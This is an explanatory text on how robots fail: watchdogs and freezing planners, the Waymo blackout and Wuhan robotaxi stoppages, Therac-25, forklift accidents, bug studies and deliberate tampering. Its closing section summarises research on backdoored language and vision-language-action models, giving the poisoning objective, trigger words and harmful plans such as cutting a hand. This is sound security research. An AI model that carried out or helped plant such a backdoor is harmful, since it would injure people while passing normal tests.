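The first term is the distance covered before the watchdog reacts, and the second is the braking distance. With a timeout of 0.1 seconds, an arm moving at 1.5 metres a second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared travels 0.15 + 0.225 = 0.375 metres before stopping. With a timeout of 0.5 seconds, it travels 0.75 + 0.225 = 0.975 metres, enough to reach someone standing almost a metre away.

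Shortening the timeout further brings smaller and smaller gains. A cut-off of a fiftieth of a second, like the Franka arm's, would reduce the distance to about 25 centimetres, nearly all of it travelled while braking. But it would also stop the arm at every brief network delay, and workers who have to restart an arm ten times a shift may look for a way to disable the check. The formula assumes a steady speed until the brakes engage, but an arm that keeps applying its last torque may speed up before then and travel further.

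A reset leaves the robot without a controller while the computer restarts, which can take anything from a fraction of a second to minutes. Afterwards, the robot may have lost its map and its record of where people were standing. It also must not resume the old command, because somebody may have approached to see what was wrong. If the cause of the lockup is still there, the robot can keep resetting indefinitely, so designers often allow only a few attempts before it must stay in a safe state and call a person.

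### When the planner rejects every move

A mobile robot can also stop moving while all its programs are running on time. *Frozone* (2020), which presents a method for navigating crowds, says the freezing robot problem occurs when the collision-avoidance software calculates that every possible velocity may lead to a collision. The robot then halts or oscillates, possibly without end. Trautman and Krause described the problem in 2010.

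A robot can freeze in a crowd because its planner tries to avoid everywhere people might go. A pedestrian who can walk at 1.5 metres a second in any direction could be anywhere within 3 metres of their current position after two seconds, a circle of about 28 square metres. In a crowd with one person per square metre, these circles overlap everywhere, so a planner that avoids them all cannot find a path. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion.

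The 2018 paper repeats an argument from earlier work that even perfect knowledge of each person's path would not be enough to prevent lockups. People get through crowds because they make room for one another. A planner that treats them as obstacles on fixed paths leaves out the room they would make for the robot, and in a dense crowd there may be no other gap. On this view, the planner needs to model how people and robots jointly avoid collisions.

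That makes the robot's progress depend on other people's attention. A commuter will usually step aside for a slow delivery robot, but a toddler or someone reading a phone may not. *Frozone* doesn't assume that pedestrians will cooperate, so it predicts which ones are likely to box the robot in and steers away early from the area where they would do so. It is designed for moderately dense crowds, of up to one person per square metre. Steering away early does little to help a robot that people have already surrounded.

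A watchdog won't catch a lockup in which the robot stops making progress but its planner still finishes every cycle on schedule and sends its heartbeat signal. Engineers can measure progress instead, for instance by checking whether the robot has moved closer to its goal in the past 30 seconds. If it hasn't, the robot can ask a person for help, which works well as long as someone is free to answer.

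### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the area. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

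Sometimes, though, a car also asked remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early on, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. According to the filing, they had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

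The cars made 1,593 stops, almost two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and in which, by the regulator's definition, they couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The company had at first treated the figures as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles.

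The city's records describe a few of those instances. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo to let other crews in, and another Waymo blocked a street near a burning building. One public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

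Emergency dispatchers trying to report blocked streets called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because suspending rides does not clear cars off the road. SFMTA concedes that its staff keep these records for other purposes, and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

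Koopman, the safety engineer who had criticised Cruise, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right that the cars mostly handled the dark signals. But they were also designed to wait at an intersection until they got an answer, so a staffing problem led to blocked streets.

### How a backlog stops half a fleet

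An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company runs 800 cars and has 40 remote staff, who each clear one request a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request for help every 40 minutes of driving. The fleet therefore sends 20 requests a minute, so half the staff are free at any time.

In a blackout, each car sends the staff a request about once every 10 minutes of driving. When all 800 cars are moving, they send 80 requests a minute and the staff clear 40, so the queue initially grows by 40 cars a minute. Growth slows as more cars stop, because waiting cars don't send new requests. The queue levels off at 400 stopped cars, when the 400 still driving send 40 requests a minute, as many as the staff can clear. Each stopped car then waits about 10 minutes for the staff to clear the queue ahead of it.

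Most of the increase in waiting cars happens quickly, with about 250 waiting after 10 minutes and about 350 after 20. If a manager takes half an hour to notice the problem, nearly half the fleet will be stationary.

Adding staff helps, but many more are needed. With 60 people, 200 cars would still be waiting, for a little over three minutes each, and even 80 people would only just keep up. Reducing how often the cars request help is much cheaper. If each car went back to one request every 40 minutes, the original 40 staff would eventually clear the queue.

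Real queues can be worse than this one, which assumes that a car leaves as soon as it gets an answer. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. He speculates that poor sorting and assignment of requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

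Waymo's changes mostly reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars that encounter dark lights there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its product director Chinmay Jain told city supervisors (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The arithmetic favours reducing requests, but doing so removes a human check from intersections when traffic there is most disorderly. Safety then depends on how well the cars handle dark signals on their own.

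At the supervisors' hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and agreed with city officials that it relied too much on first responders to move its cars, according to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) official summary. The supervisors doubted that the promised changes were enough (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Waymo cars were stranded again on 4 July 2026. SFMTA has asked state regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them.

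### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The lockup in Wuhan was more sudden. Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping on the city's roads at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). Some stopped on elevated roads and expressways, with passengers inside and fast traffic around them. Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars being rear-ended.

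Some passengers reached help much more easily than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one whose screen displayed a message to stay belted in because staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. The door opened normally and he walked away. Another passenger pressed the button repeatedly, and each time the system hung up. He phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

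The police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure", which is too vague to identify the cause. A commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as programmed, but it cites no investigation. The city's transport bureau had promised in April to publish its findings, but FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed.

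The lost-connection theory fits the agent's remark about the network and would explain why so many cars stopped on the same evening. If it is correct, this was a common-cause failure, and nothing was wrong with the cars. But Caixin Global puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, and nobody has publicly explained why roughly a hundred stopped and the others apparently did not.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In April the national authorities called for a safety review and stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, so companies could not add cars to their fleets (Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026)). The review ended in late June and the authorities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to unnamed people cited in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By August passengers could again hail the cars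 in some outlying parts of Wuhan.

A draft Chinese national standard completed on 16 June allows remote assistance, but the driving system must not depend on it. If communication becomes unstable or remote help fails, the car must bring itself to a safe stop using its own computers (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). Manufacturers must also document how their cars handle faults and provide evidence that can be checked. In August China announced its first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles (Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). It has also proposed road safety legislation that sets out manufacturers' responsibilities (OECD, 2026, *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform*). The United States had no federal law on the safety of autonomous vehicles as of May (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi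 licenses over a glitch*).

The draft standard's requirement is sensible, but its effect depends on what counts as a safe stop. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan stoppages as a deliberate safety strategy. If that is right, the cars stopped as their designers intended, even though they were on elevated roads in the dark.

### When stopping is unsafe

A safe state is a condition that a robot can enter and hold without endangering anyone. Standing still is a safe state for most factory arms. Pressing the emergency stop either cuts power to the arm's motors at once or brings the arm to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Spring-loaded brakes typically clamp the joints when the power goes off, so the arm stays in place without power. There are exceptions, such as when an arm has pinned someone against a wall.

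A similar concept for driverless cars is the minimal risk condition, the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith wants the standard that defines levels of driving automation to set a minimum for what counts as this condition. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car can manage without one.

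A robotaxi that stops in a motorway lane can be hit from behind. A driver approaching it at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs 45 + 75 = 120 metres to stop, and may not see the car in time round a bend or in fog. A failing robotaxi should therefore slow down, switch on its hazard lights and reach the shoulder. To do that after its main computer has failed, it needs working steering and brakes, a view to the side and behind, and enough planning ability to find a gap. In practice, that requires a second computer with its own power supply. The car must also manage without remote staff, who may be busy or out of contact.

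A walking humanoid has less time because during part of each step it is tipping forward and relies on the next foot landing in the right place. If its joints lock in mid-stride, it topples, and if it loses power, it collapses along with anything it is carrying. Balance control has to keep running until both feet are on the ground and the robot can crouch or sit. In Figure's Helix 02, a neural network handles balance, so that network and the sensors feeding it would have to keep working if the layers above failed.

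If a drone's rotors stop at 50 metres, it hits the ground about 3.2 seconds later at roughly 31 metres a second, ignoring air resistance. A drone can stop in the air by hovering, but only while its battery lasts, and it drifts without a good position estimate. Its stabilisation and height measurement must keep working, and it must keep enough charge in reserve to land somewhere clear of people.

When a surgical robot fails, the right response depends on what the instrument is doing. Holding still is usually sensible if the instrument is resting inside the patient. If it is pulling on tissue, or the patient coughs, a rigid arm can cause a tear, and a power cut that opens the gripper could release a clamped artery. The robot needs to keep its grip, limit its force and let staff free the instrument and withdraw it by hand. A surgical team is already in the room to do this, unlike with a robotaxi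 stopped on an elevated road.

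## Bugs left by developers

The rule that discarded Elaine Herzberg's past positions was a bug, and so was the setting that let a minor weather task hold up Mars Pathfinder's computer. Because every copy of a program has the same bugs, one developer's mistake can affect a whole fleet.

### Five places where a bug can enter

A bug can enter a robot through its requirements, code or settings, the way its components are connected, or an update. Knowing the source helps because a different person could have noticed the bug in each case.

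Requirements describe what a robot should do. Suppose a delivery robot's requirements are to stop for people and dogs, but nobody has thought of the lead between them. The programmers can follow the requirements perfectly and the robot will still drive into the lead. Comparing the program with the requirements won't reveal the omission. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, judged that most computer-related accidents came from errors in requirements, not from mistakes in code.

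A code bug is code that differs from what the developers meant to write. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the software calculated a robot's turning speed with the wrong sign, so a left turn registered as a right turn. A programmer who knew what the calculation was for could have spotted the mistake.

A robot's settings, such as speed limits and forbidden zones, differ from site to site, so the same code can be safe in one building and dangerous in another. The person who changes a setting may never have seen the code.

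Components that work on their own can also fail when combined. Chen and colleagues studied software built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework in which programs exchange messages under agreed names. If the laser scanner's program publishes its readings as "laser_scan" but the mapping program subscribes to "scan", the map gets no data, even though each program would pass its own tests.

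Finally, an update can break something that used to work, even when nobody changes the robot itself. Some robots send their planning questions to an outside language model, which its owner may replace. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts 23 bugs in a category that includes robots failing to work with a different version of such a model.

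### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose computer moved its parts and fired its beam. It contained no AI and wasn't a robot in the usual sense, but its harmful software bugs have an unusually detailed public history. Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that it massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987.

The machine treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable held in the beam's path. For electron treatment, it used a much weaker beam and rotated the turntable to a different position. If the machine fired the strong beam while the turntable was in the electron position, it would burn the patient.

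On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered a patient's prescription and noticed that she had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until the screen displayed "beam ready". She had done the job for some time, so this took only a few seconds.

Several software tasks ran at once and shared data, including one that set the strength of the beam and another that moved the turntable. As Leveson and Turner explain, the beam task stopped checking the prescription once a flag showed that data entry was complete, and the machine then took about eight seconds to set its magnets. A correction the operator made during that time reached the turntable task but not the beam task. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings, and the software apparently did not check that the two matched.

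The machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54", a message that the hospital's manual did not explain. It also displayed a dose of 6 units of radiation, out of the 202 the operator had requested. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient's doctors had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that he may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died of complications five months later.

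Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the message. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, went through the procedure with the operator until they found that the overdose depended on how fast she typed. AECL could reproduce the overdose only after Hager told its engineer to work faster.

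An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug. Whenever a new class of students started using the one at the University of Chicago, it blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. The physicist Frank Borger traced the trouble to unusual ways of editing the prescription. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for the same protection.

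Years of use on the Therac-20 would therefore have made the code look safer than it was. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that reused software is safe because it has been run a lot, since safety depends on the whole system around it. They also report that in September 1985 AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that its latest modifications had cut the machine's hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient there developed burns that December, the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned, partly because of that figure.

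Leveson's *The Therac-25*, written three decades after the accidents, reports that engineers still often replace standard hardware backups and interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft and weapons. Where hardware backups remain, software often controls them.

### The pallet vehicle of May 2019

A wrong setting can injure someone even when the code works as intended. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* summarises an accident record from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. On 24 May 2019, a worker was putting labels on pallets beside a driverless pallet vehicle. Its software had excluded the area where she was working, but somebody had changed that area to "free". The vehicle put down a pallet of tile there and pinned her against another pallet, dislocating and fracturing her hip. A coworker pressed the emergency stop at the back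 of the vehicle, but it failed.

The summary does not identify who changed the zone or explain why, but nothing in it suggests malice. If the change was a mistake, it was a settings bug, and the vehicle drove where its settings allowed.

The emergency stop also had a fault, and its cause is unknown too. If a switch wore out, the failure was random; if the circuit was badly designed, it was systematic. Either kind of fault can go unnoticed for months because people rarely press a stop button, whereas a broken wheel is obvious the same day.

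Both problems have easy remedies. The site could have treated the new zone like a code change and sent a second person to check who worked there before the vehicle used it. Staff could also have pressed every stop button at the start of each shift.

### Counting bugs in AI-driven robots

Liao and colleagues collected reports from 80 open-source projects for AI-driven robots, all of which can run on real hardware, to find out which bugs are common. They started with 6,813 issues and proposed changes, and 17,127 commits, which are records of changes to the code. They kept reports that developers had labelled as bugs and answered, then dropped any that had no harmful effect or that they could not confirm, either by reproducing the bug or from clear images of someone else reproducing it. This left 885 bugs, which researchers working in pairs labelled by symptom, cause and the part of the software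 affected.

The table shows some of the most important symptoms. Its last column shows the total number of bugs that Liao and colleagues traced to ordinary software causes, such as a wrong value in a variable, rather than to causes specific to AI-driven robots.

| Symptom | Bugs | Ordinary software cause |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 170 | 156 |
| Unreliable output from the AI | 104 | 79 |
| Abnormal movement, such as a jittering arm | 89 | 87 |
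| Hangs | 88 | 81 |
| Conflicts and collisions | 42 | 35 |

The study's totals are inconsistent. Its fifteen symptom counts add up to 840, but the percentages beside them are calculated from 941, which includes another 101 entries with an unknown symptom. The counts for the eight symptoms that Liao and colleagues consider specific to AI-driven robots add up to 348, but they report 316 in the text. The counts for individual symptoms are therefore more useful than the percentages.

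The table suggests that developers should check the ordinary code first, although Liao and colleagues emphasise the AI's reasoning as a source of trouble. They are right that faults in the AI model or its training data often lead to unreliable output, but about three-quarters of the bugs with that symptom had ordinary causes. So did nearly all the bugs that caused abnormal movement. For example, a robot arm with a good model may jitter because one joint has the wrong starting value.

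The most common cause overall, with 174 bugs, was incorrect assignment, in which the program gives a variable the wrong value. Another 165 bugs involved missing or misused access checks, some of which an intruder might be able to exploit, and 124 involved one piece of software calling another incorrectly. Only 17 came from tasks interfering with each other's timing.

That last number is probably too low, because timing bugs are the hardest to reproduce. The Therac-25 bug would not have qualified for the study until Hager worked out how fast to type to trigger it. The sample also includes many harmless bugs, such as 136 display errors, 94 of them in simulation software. The study is good evidence of what developers report and repair, but it doesn't measure how often working robots injure people.

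*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia et al., 2020) classified 499 bugs from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source systems for driverless cars, by 13 root causes and 20 symptoms. The study predates vision-language-action models, so it is mainly useful as history.

### Bugs between components

Chen and colleagues looked only at bugs in how a robot's parts interact. They searched 1,402 closed bug reports from ten ROS projects, found 364 such bugs and studied 121 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 83 arose between programs on the robot, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its surroundings.

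Some of the bugs between programs depended on timing. In one, a navigation program received a new map and released the memory that held the old one. This crashed the program only if a laser scan arrived at the same moment, because another part of the program then tried to read the old map.

In one hardware example, a steering controller sent speeds, although its documentation said it sent positions. Suppose a program sends 0.5 to turn the wheel to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. If the hardware treats the number as 0.5 radians per second, the wheel reaches the right angle after one second and keeps turning. The number is valid in both cases, so checking its size would not catch the error.

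In a third case, developers had not added an obstacle's shape to the model that a robot arm used to check for collisions, so the arm could plan a path straight through the obstacle.

Chen and colleagues could determine the effect of 86 bugs. The most common effect was a crash, which 27 of them caused. Seven bugs prevented the robot from ending an action properly. One left a robot repeating its last velocity command after an error that the program didn't handle. As an example of the danger, they cite another case in which pressing "cancel" crashed the control program, and the robot kept moving even after it had hit an obstacle.

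Most of these bugs were easy to fix once found. Developers fixed 73 of the 121 with one of 22 recurring kinds of change, such as correcting a name or making one task wait for another.

### What each method catches and misses

In a code review, another developer reads a change before it goes into the robot and, if they read carefully, can catch a wrong sign or a missing check. Timing bugs are much harder to see because they depend on the order in which two pieces of code run, and each piece may look correct. If two tasks have ten steps each, the processor can interleave them in 184,756 different orders.

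Static analysis examines code without running it. Chen and colleagues mention a tool for this called ROSDiscover, which finds programs waiting for messages that nothing sends, so it would catch the "laser_scan" mistake. It would have more trouble in a building with two robots if the second robot's mapping program received the first robot's scans, because every message would still have a sender and a receiver.

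Developers can also test the software with many random or strange inputs, which is called fuzzing. Most fuzzing tools for ROS detect crashes, memory errors and clashes between tasks. They miss a robot that rejects every job it receives, because nothing has crashed. To catch that, somebody has to write down what the robot should have done, which Chen and colleagues note takes a lot of manual work.

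In simulation, the robot's software runs in a virtual world, where it can meet thousands of obstacles overnight without hurting anyone. This is a good way to find a planner that doesn't look for a new route when something blocks the old one. But simulators have bugs too. Simulation was the largest category in Liao and colleagues' study, with 230 of the 885 bugs, and 40 bugs produced results that contradicted real physics. A simulator will also hide every missed deadline if it pauses its world while the robot's software calculates.

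Regression tests are old tests that developers run again after each change. Ideally, they include one for every bug the developers have fixed, to show whether the repair still works. AECL would have benefited from better regression tests, since it found a problem with the "cursor up" key early in 1985 and again that summer, and both times thought it had fixed the problem. Leveson and Turner could not determine whether the problem was related to the deaths in Tyler.

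No set of tests can cover every situation. A robot with 20 on-off settings has 1,048,576 possible combinations, and testing each one for a minute would take about two years. Eight well-chosen tests can try every pair of settings in all four combinations, so developers can reliably find a bug that needs two particular settings, but they may miss one that needs three.

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a few robots before the rest. This limits the damage from bugs that show up quickly, but rare bugs can get through. If a bug appears on average once in 1,000 days of running, ten robots have only about a 7 percent chance of revealing it in a week, while a fleet of 1,000 will run into it about once a day. A small trial also can't reveal problems that depend on the size of the fleet, like Waymo's flood of confirmation requests in the San Francisco blackout.

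Formal proof is the most thorough of these methods. Developers state a property and prove mathematically that the program has it for every input and every order of events in their model. The Therac-25's developers could have tried to prove that the beam never turns on unless its strength matches the position of the turntable. An attempt would have exposed the timing bug without anyone having to trigger it by typing fast. However, the proof would not cover a faulty position sensor unless the model included one. Formal proof is also hard to apply to a learned controller, partly because nobody can write an exact formula for which camera images contain a person.

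### When the specification is wrong

All these methods check the robot against somebody's idea of correct behaviour, so a robot can pass every check and still kill someone if that idea is wrong.

In 2015, a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State sounded an alarm and stopped because its sensors had detected an object in its path. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks to remove a piece of plastic. He was outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted, and the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

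The forklift was working as designed. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019) explain in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* that it started moving again automatically after someone removed an obstruction. The manufacturer required workers to activate the emergency stop before removing an obstruction. A code reviewer would have found that the program matched its specification, and a formal proof that the forklift moved only when its sensors detected no obstruction could have been correct.

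This was arguably not a bug. The manufacturer knew about the hazard and gave instructions for avoiding it, and FACE, the state's fatality investigation programme, found signs on the vehicle warning workers not to stand beneath the raised forks. The automatic restart was also deliberate. On this view, the specification included what a trained worker had to do as well as what the forklift did, and the worker did not follow it.

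The better argument is that the requirements contained a bug. Developers intended the forklift to restart, but not with a man under the forks. The rule treated a clear sensor reading as evidence that it was safe to move, even though the sensors did not cover the space where someone clearing the forks was likely to be. This made the forklift most dangerous just after a person had removed whatever had stopped it. A written instruction was weak protection, because a worker who saw a stopped vehicle and a piece of plastic could easily think it was safe to pull the plastic out.

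FACE recommended that employers train their workers, put the manufacturer's safety requirements into written procedures and carry out spot checks. These steps are sensible for employers, who usually can't rewrite the software. The manufacturer could do more by changing the restart rule, which would protect even workers who forgot their training.

Requiring a person to restart the forklift after every stop would take up a lot of staff time. If 20 forklifts each stopped 30 times a shift, staff would have to restart them 600 times, which would take ten hours at a minute each. Workers would soon be pressing the button without looking. A narrower rule could let a forklift continue by itself when a pedestrian has walked past and the forks are down. If the forks were raised, it would stay stopped until someone pressed a button from a spot with a clear view under the forks.

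## Malicious corruption of software, models and inputs

In malicious corruption, someone deliberately alters a robot, which then acts wrongly on its own. The result can be the same as with the forklift's restart rule, but the people who wrote that rule meant no harm. What the attacker alters determines how long the change lasts, how visible it is and who could make it.

| What the attacker alters | How long the change lasts | How visible it is | Who could make it |
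|---|---|---|---|
| Program or update | Until someone installs clean software | Low, since the altered program may also control the display | Staff at the manufacturer or a supplier, a technician, an intruder |
| Calibration and safety settings | Until someone restores them | Low, since a small change looks like wear | An operator, a contractor, an intruder |
| Training data or model weights | As long as the model is in use, sometimes even after retraining | Very low until the trigger appears | Anyone who supplies data, tunes the model or distributes it |
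| What the sensors detect | Usually while the object or sign is in view | Often in plain sight, though people may not recognise it as an attack | Anyone who can put something in front of the robot |

A corrupted update can do the most damage, because it can replace any part of the program and reach a whole fleet. The head of VicOne, a security company, told the Taiwanese news site iThome (2026) that flaws in the update process of Ecovacs household robots would let attackers insert malicious code. Attackers gain less control by changing a robot's settings, but these are easier to change because technicians have to adjust them at every site.

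### Two millimetres off course

The best-known study of altered settings is *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), in which Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues examined a factory arm made by ABB. ABB has since fixed or mitigated the flaws they found, but the study is still a good explanation of how a small change can do harm without setting off an alarm.

A setting called the proportional gain determines how hard each joint's servo pushes for a given gap between the measured and target angles. If overcoming friction takes 10 units of push, the joint lags 0.1 degrees behind its target with a gain of 100 units per degree, and 0.2 degrees with a gain of 50. Real controllers also have terms that reduce the lag over time, but these may not remove it while the arm is moving.

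When Quarta and colleagues halved the gain for the arm's first joint and had the arm move in a straight line, its tool strayed from the normal path by less than 2 millimetres. They point out that such a small deviation can ruin a workpiece, and that a slightly misplaced weld could weaken a car body. Every arm lags a little, so a position alarm has to tolerate some error, and an attacker can stay within that tolerance.

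Altered calibration can be even harder to detect. The controller corrects each raw sensor reading by a stored amount. If someone changes that correction by 0.1 degrees at the base joint of a 0.8-metre arm, the tool will be about 1.4 millimetres from where it should be. The controller still calculates that the joint is on target because its check uses the same altered number. Measuring the finished parts would reveal the problem. A large change is easier to catch because it makes the motor move erratically, and the controller may then stop the arm.

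The settings also included speed limits and the characteristics of the brakes. If someone raises a speed limit, the software checks the arm's speed against the new limit and does not detect when the arm exceeds the original one, even though no component has failed.

In another test, the researchers altered the software of the handheld unit that operators use to control the arm, so that its screen showed manual mode with the motors off while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. A worker who trusted the screen could have walked up to an arm that was about to move. This model works inside a cage and has a wired emergency stop, which limits the danger. The researchers were more worried about arms that work beside people, such as ABB's YuMi. Some versions of YuMi switch between manual and automatic mode entirely in software. The researchers examined YuMi's code but had no YuMi to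 test.

They also prepared settings meant to make the arm damage itself, but did not run them. They showed the settings to a technician who normally operated the arm, and he confirmed that they would be destructive. The evidence for physical destruction is therefore weaker than for the 2-millimetre deviation and the false display, which the researchers produced on real equipment.

Quarta and colleagues also surveyed people who work with industrial robots. Of the 20 who replied, more than half did not consider a cyberattack realistic, and 28 percent did not restrict who could use the robot's controller. In many cases, employees were not accountable for changes they made to a robot's program. Without that accountability, a company would struggle to tell a malicious edit from a careless one. Twenty replies are too few to show how common these problems are.

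### Backdoors in a robot's planner

A backdoor is a hidden link between a trigger and some harmful behaviour, which an attacker trains into a model. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so it passes any test that doesn't include the trigger. The trigger can be a word or an object. *State Backdoor* (2026) instead uses the state of the robot arm, which a filter on camera images would not detect.

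In October 2026, researchers from Binghamton University presented a backdoor attack and a defence at IROS, a major robotics conference, as DeGeurin (2026) reported in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack, which targets robots that get their plans from a large language model on a central server. The robot's supplier usually leaves that model unchanged and trains a "soft prompt", a small set of numbers placed before every request to steer the model toward, say, kitchen work. The attacker supplies the training data or does the training, and needs no access to the server's model or the robot's hardware.

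The training minimises the sum of two errors:

*E*(ordinary request, correct plan) + *E*(request with trigger, harmful plan)

The first term keeps the robot performing its normal tasks well. The second trains the model to produce the attacker's plan when the trigger is present. In the main experiments, that plan was to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven openly available models on household tasks, with two trigger words for each model. When a request contained a trigger, the models produced 97.3 to 100 percent of the harmful steps. Without a trigger, they scored at least 99.4 percent on a measure of how rarely harmful steps appeared.

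The researchers also ran plans for six ordinary tasks in a household simulator, using five of the models. For all five, the average success rate was slightly higher after the attack than before. Results for individual tasks changed much more, and one model's success rate at petting a cat fell from 73.8 to 36.9 percent. Someone with a clean copy of the model might notice such a drop, but a customer who buys only the corrupted version has nothing to compare it with.

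Crude backdoors are easier to discover because unintended words can activate them. When the researchers planted ten hand-picked triggers, other words also set off the harmful plan up to 71.6 percent of the time. With triggers chosen by their optimisation method, the figure was 2.5 percent.

The researchers then tried the attack on a real robot arm mounted on a wheeled base. When they asked it to serve an apple and included a trigger word, it put a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and made a cutting motion on a toy hand. This shows that a robot can carry out the harmful plan, but the high success rates are for written plans, not physical actions. The study also covered only household tasks and small, non-proprietary models with at most 8 billion parameters.

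The assumption about the attacker is realistic. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) reports that Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, said many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party.

### Backdoors in models that move the arm directly

A vision-language-action model may produce movements without writing a plan, so there may be no text such as "cut hand" for anyone to notice. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in such a model and ran it on a real arm. For each of four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl, they trained the model on 200 normal demonstrations and two poisoned ones. The poisoned demonstrations kept the normal instruction but taught the arm to put a blue cup, which was also the backdoor's trigger,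 on a white plate.

When the cup that triggered the backdoor was on the table, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its proper task in 72. Without the cup, it succeeded at its proper task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a model without the backdoor, a difference too small to reveal the attack.

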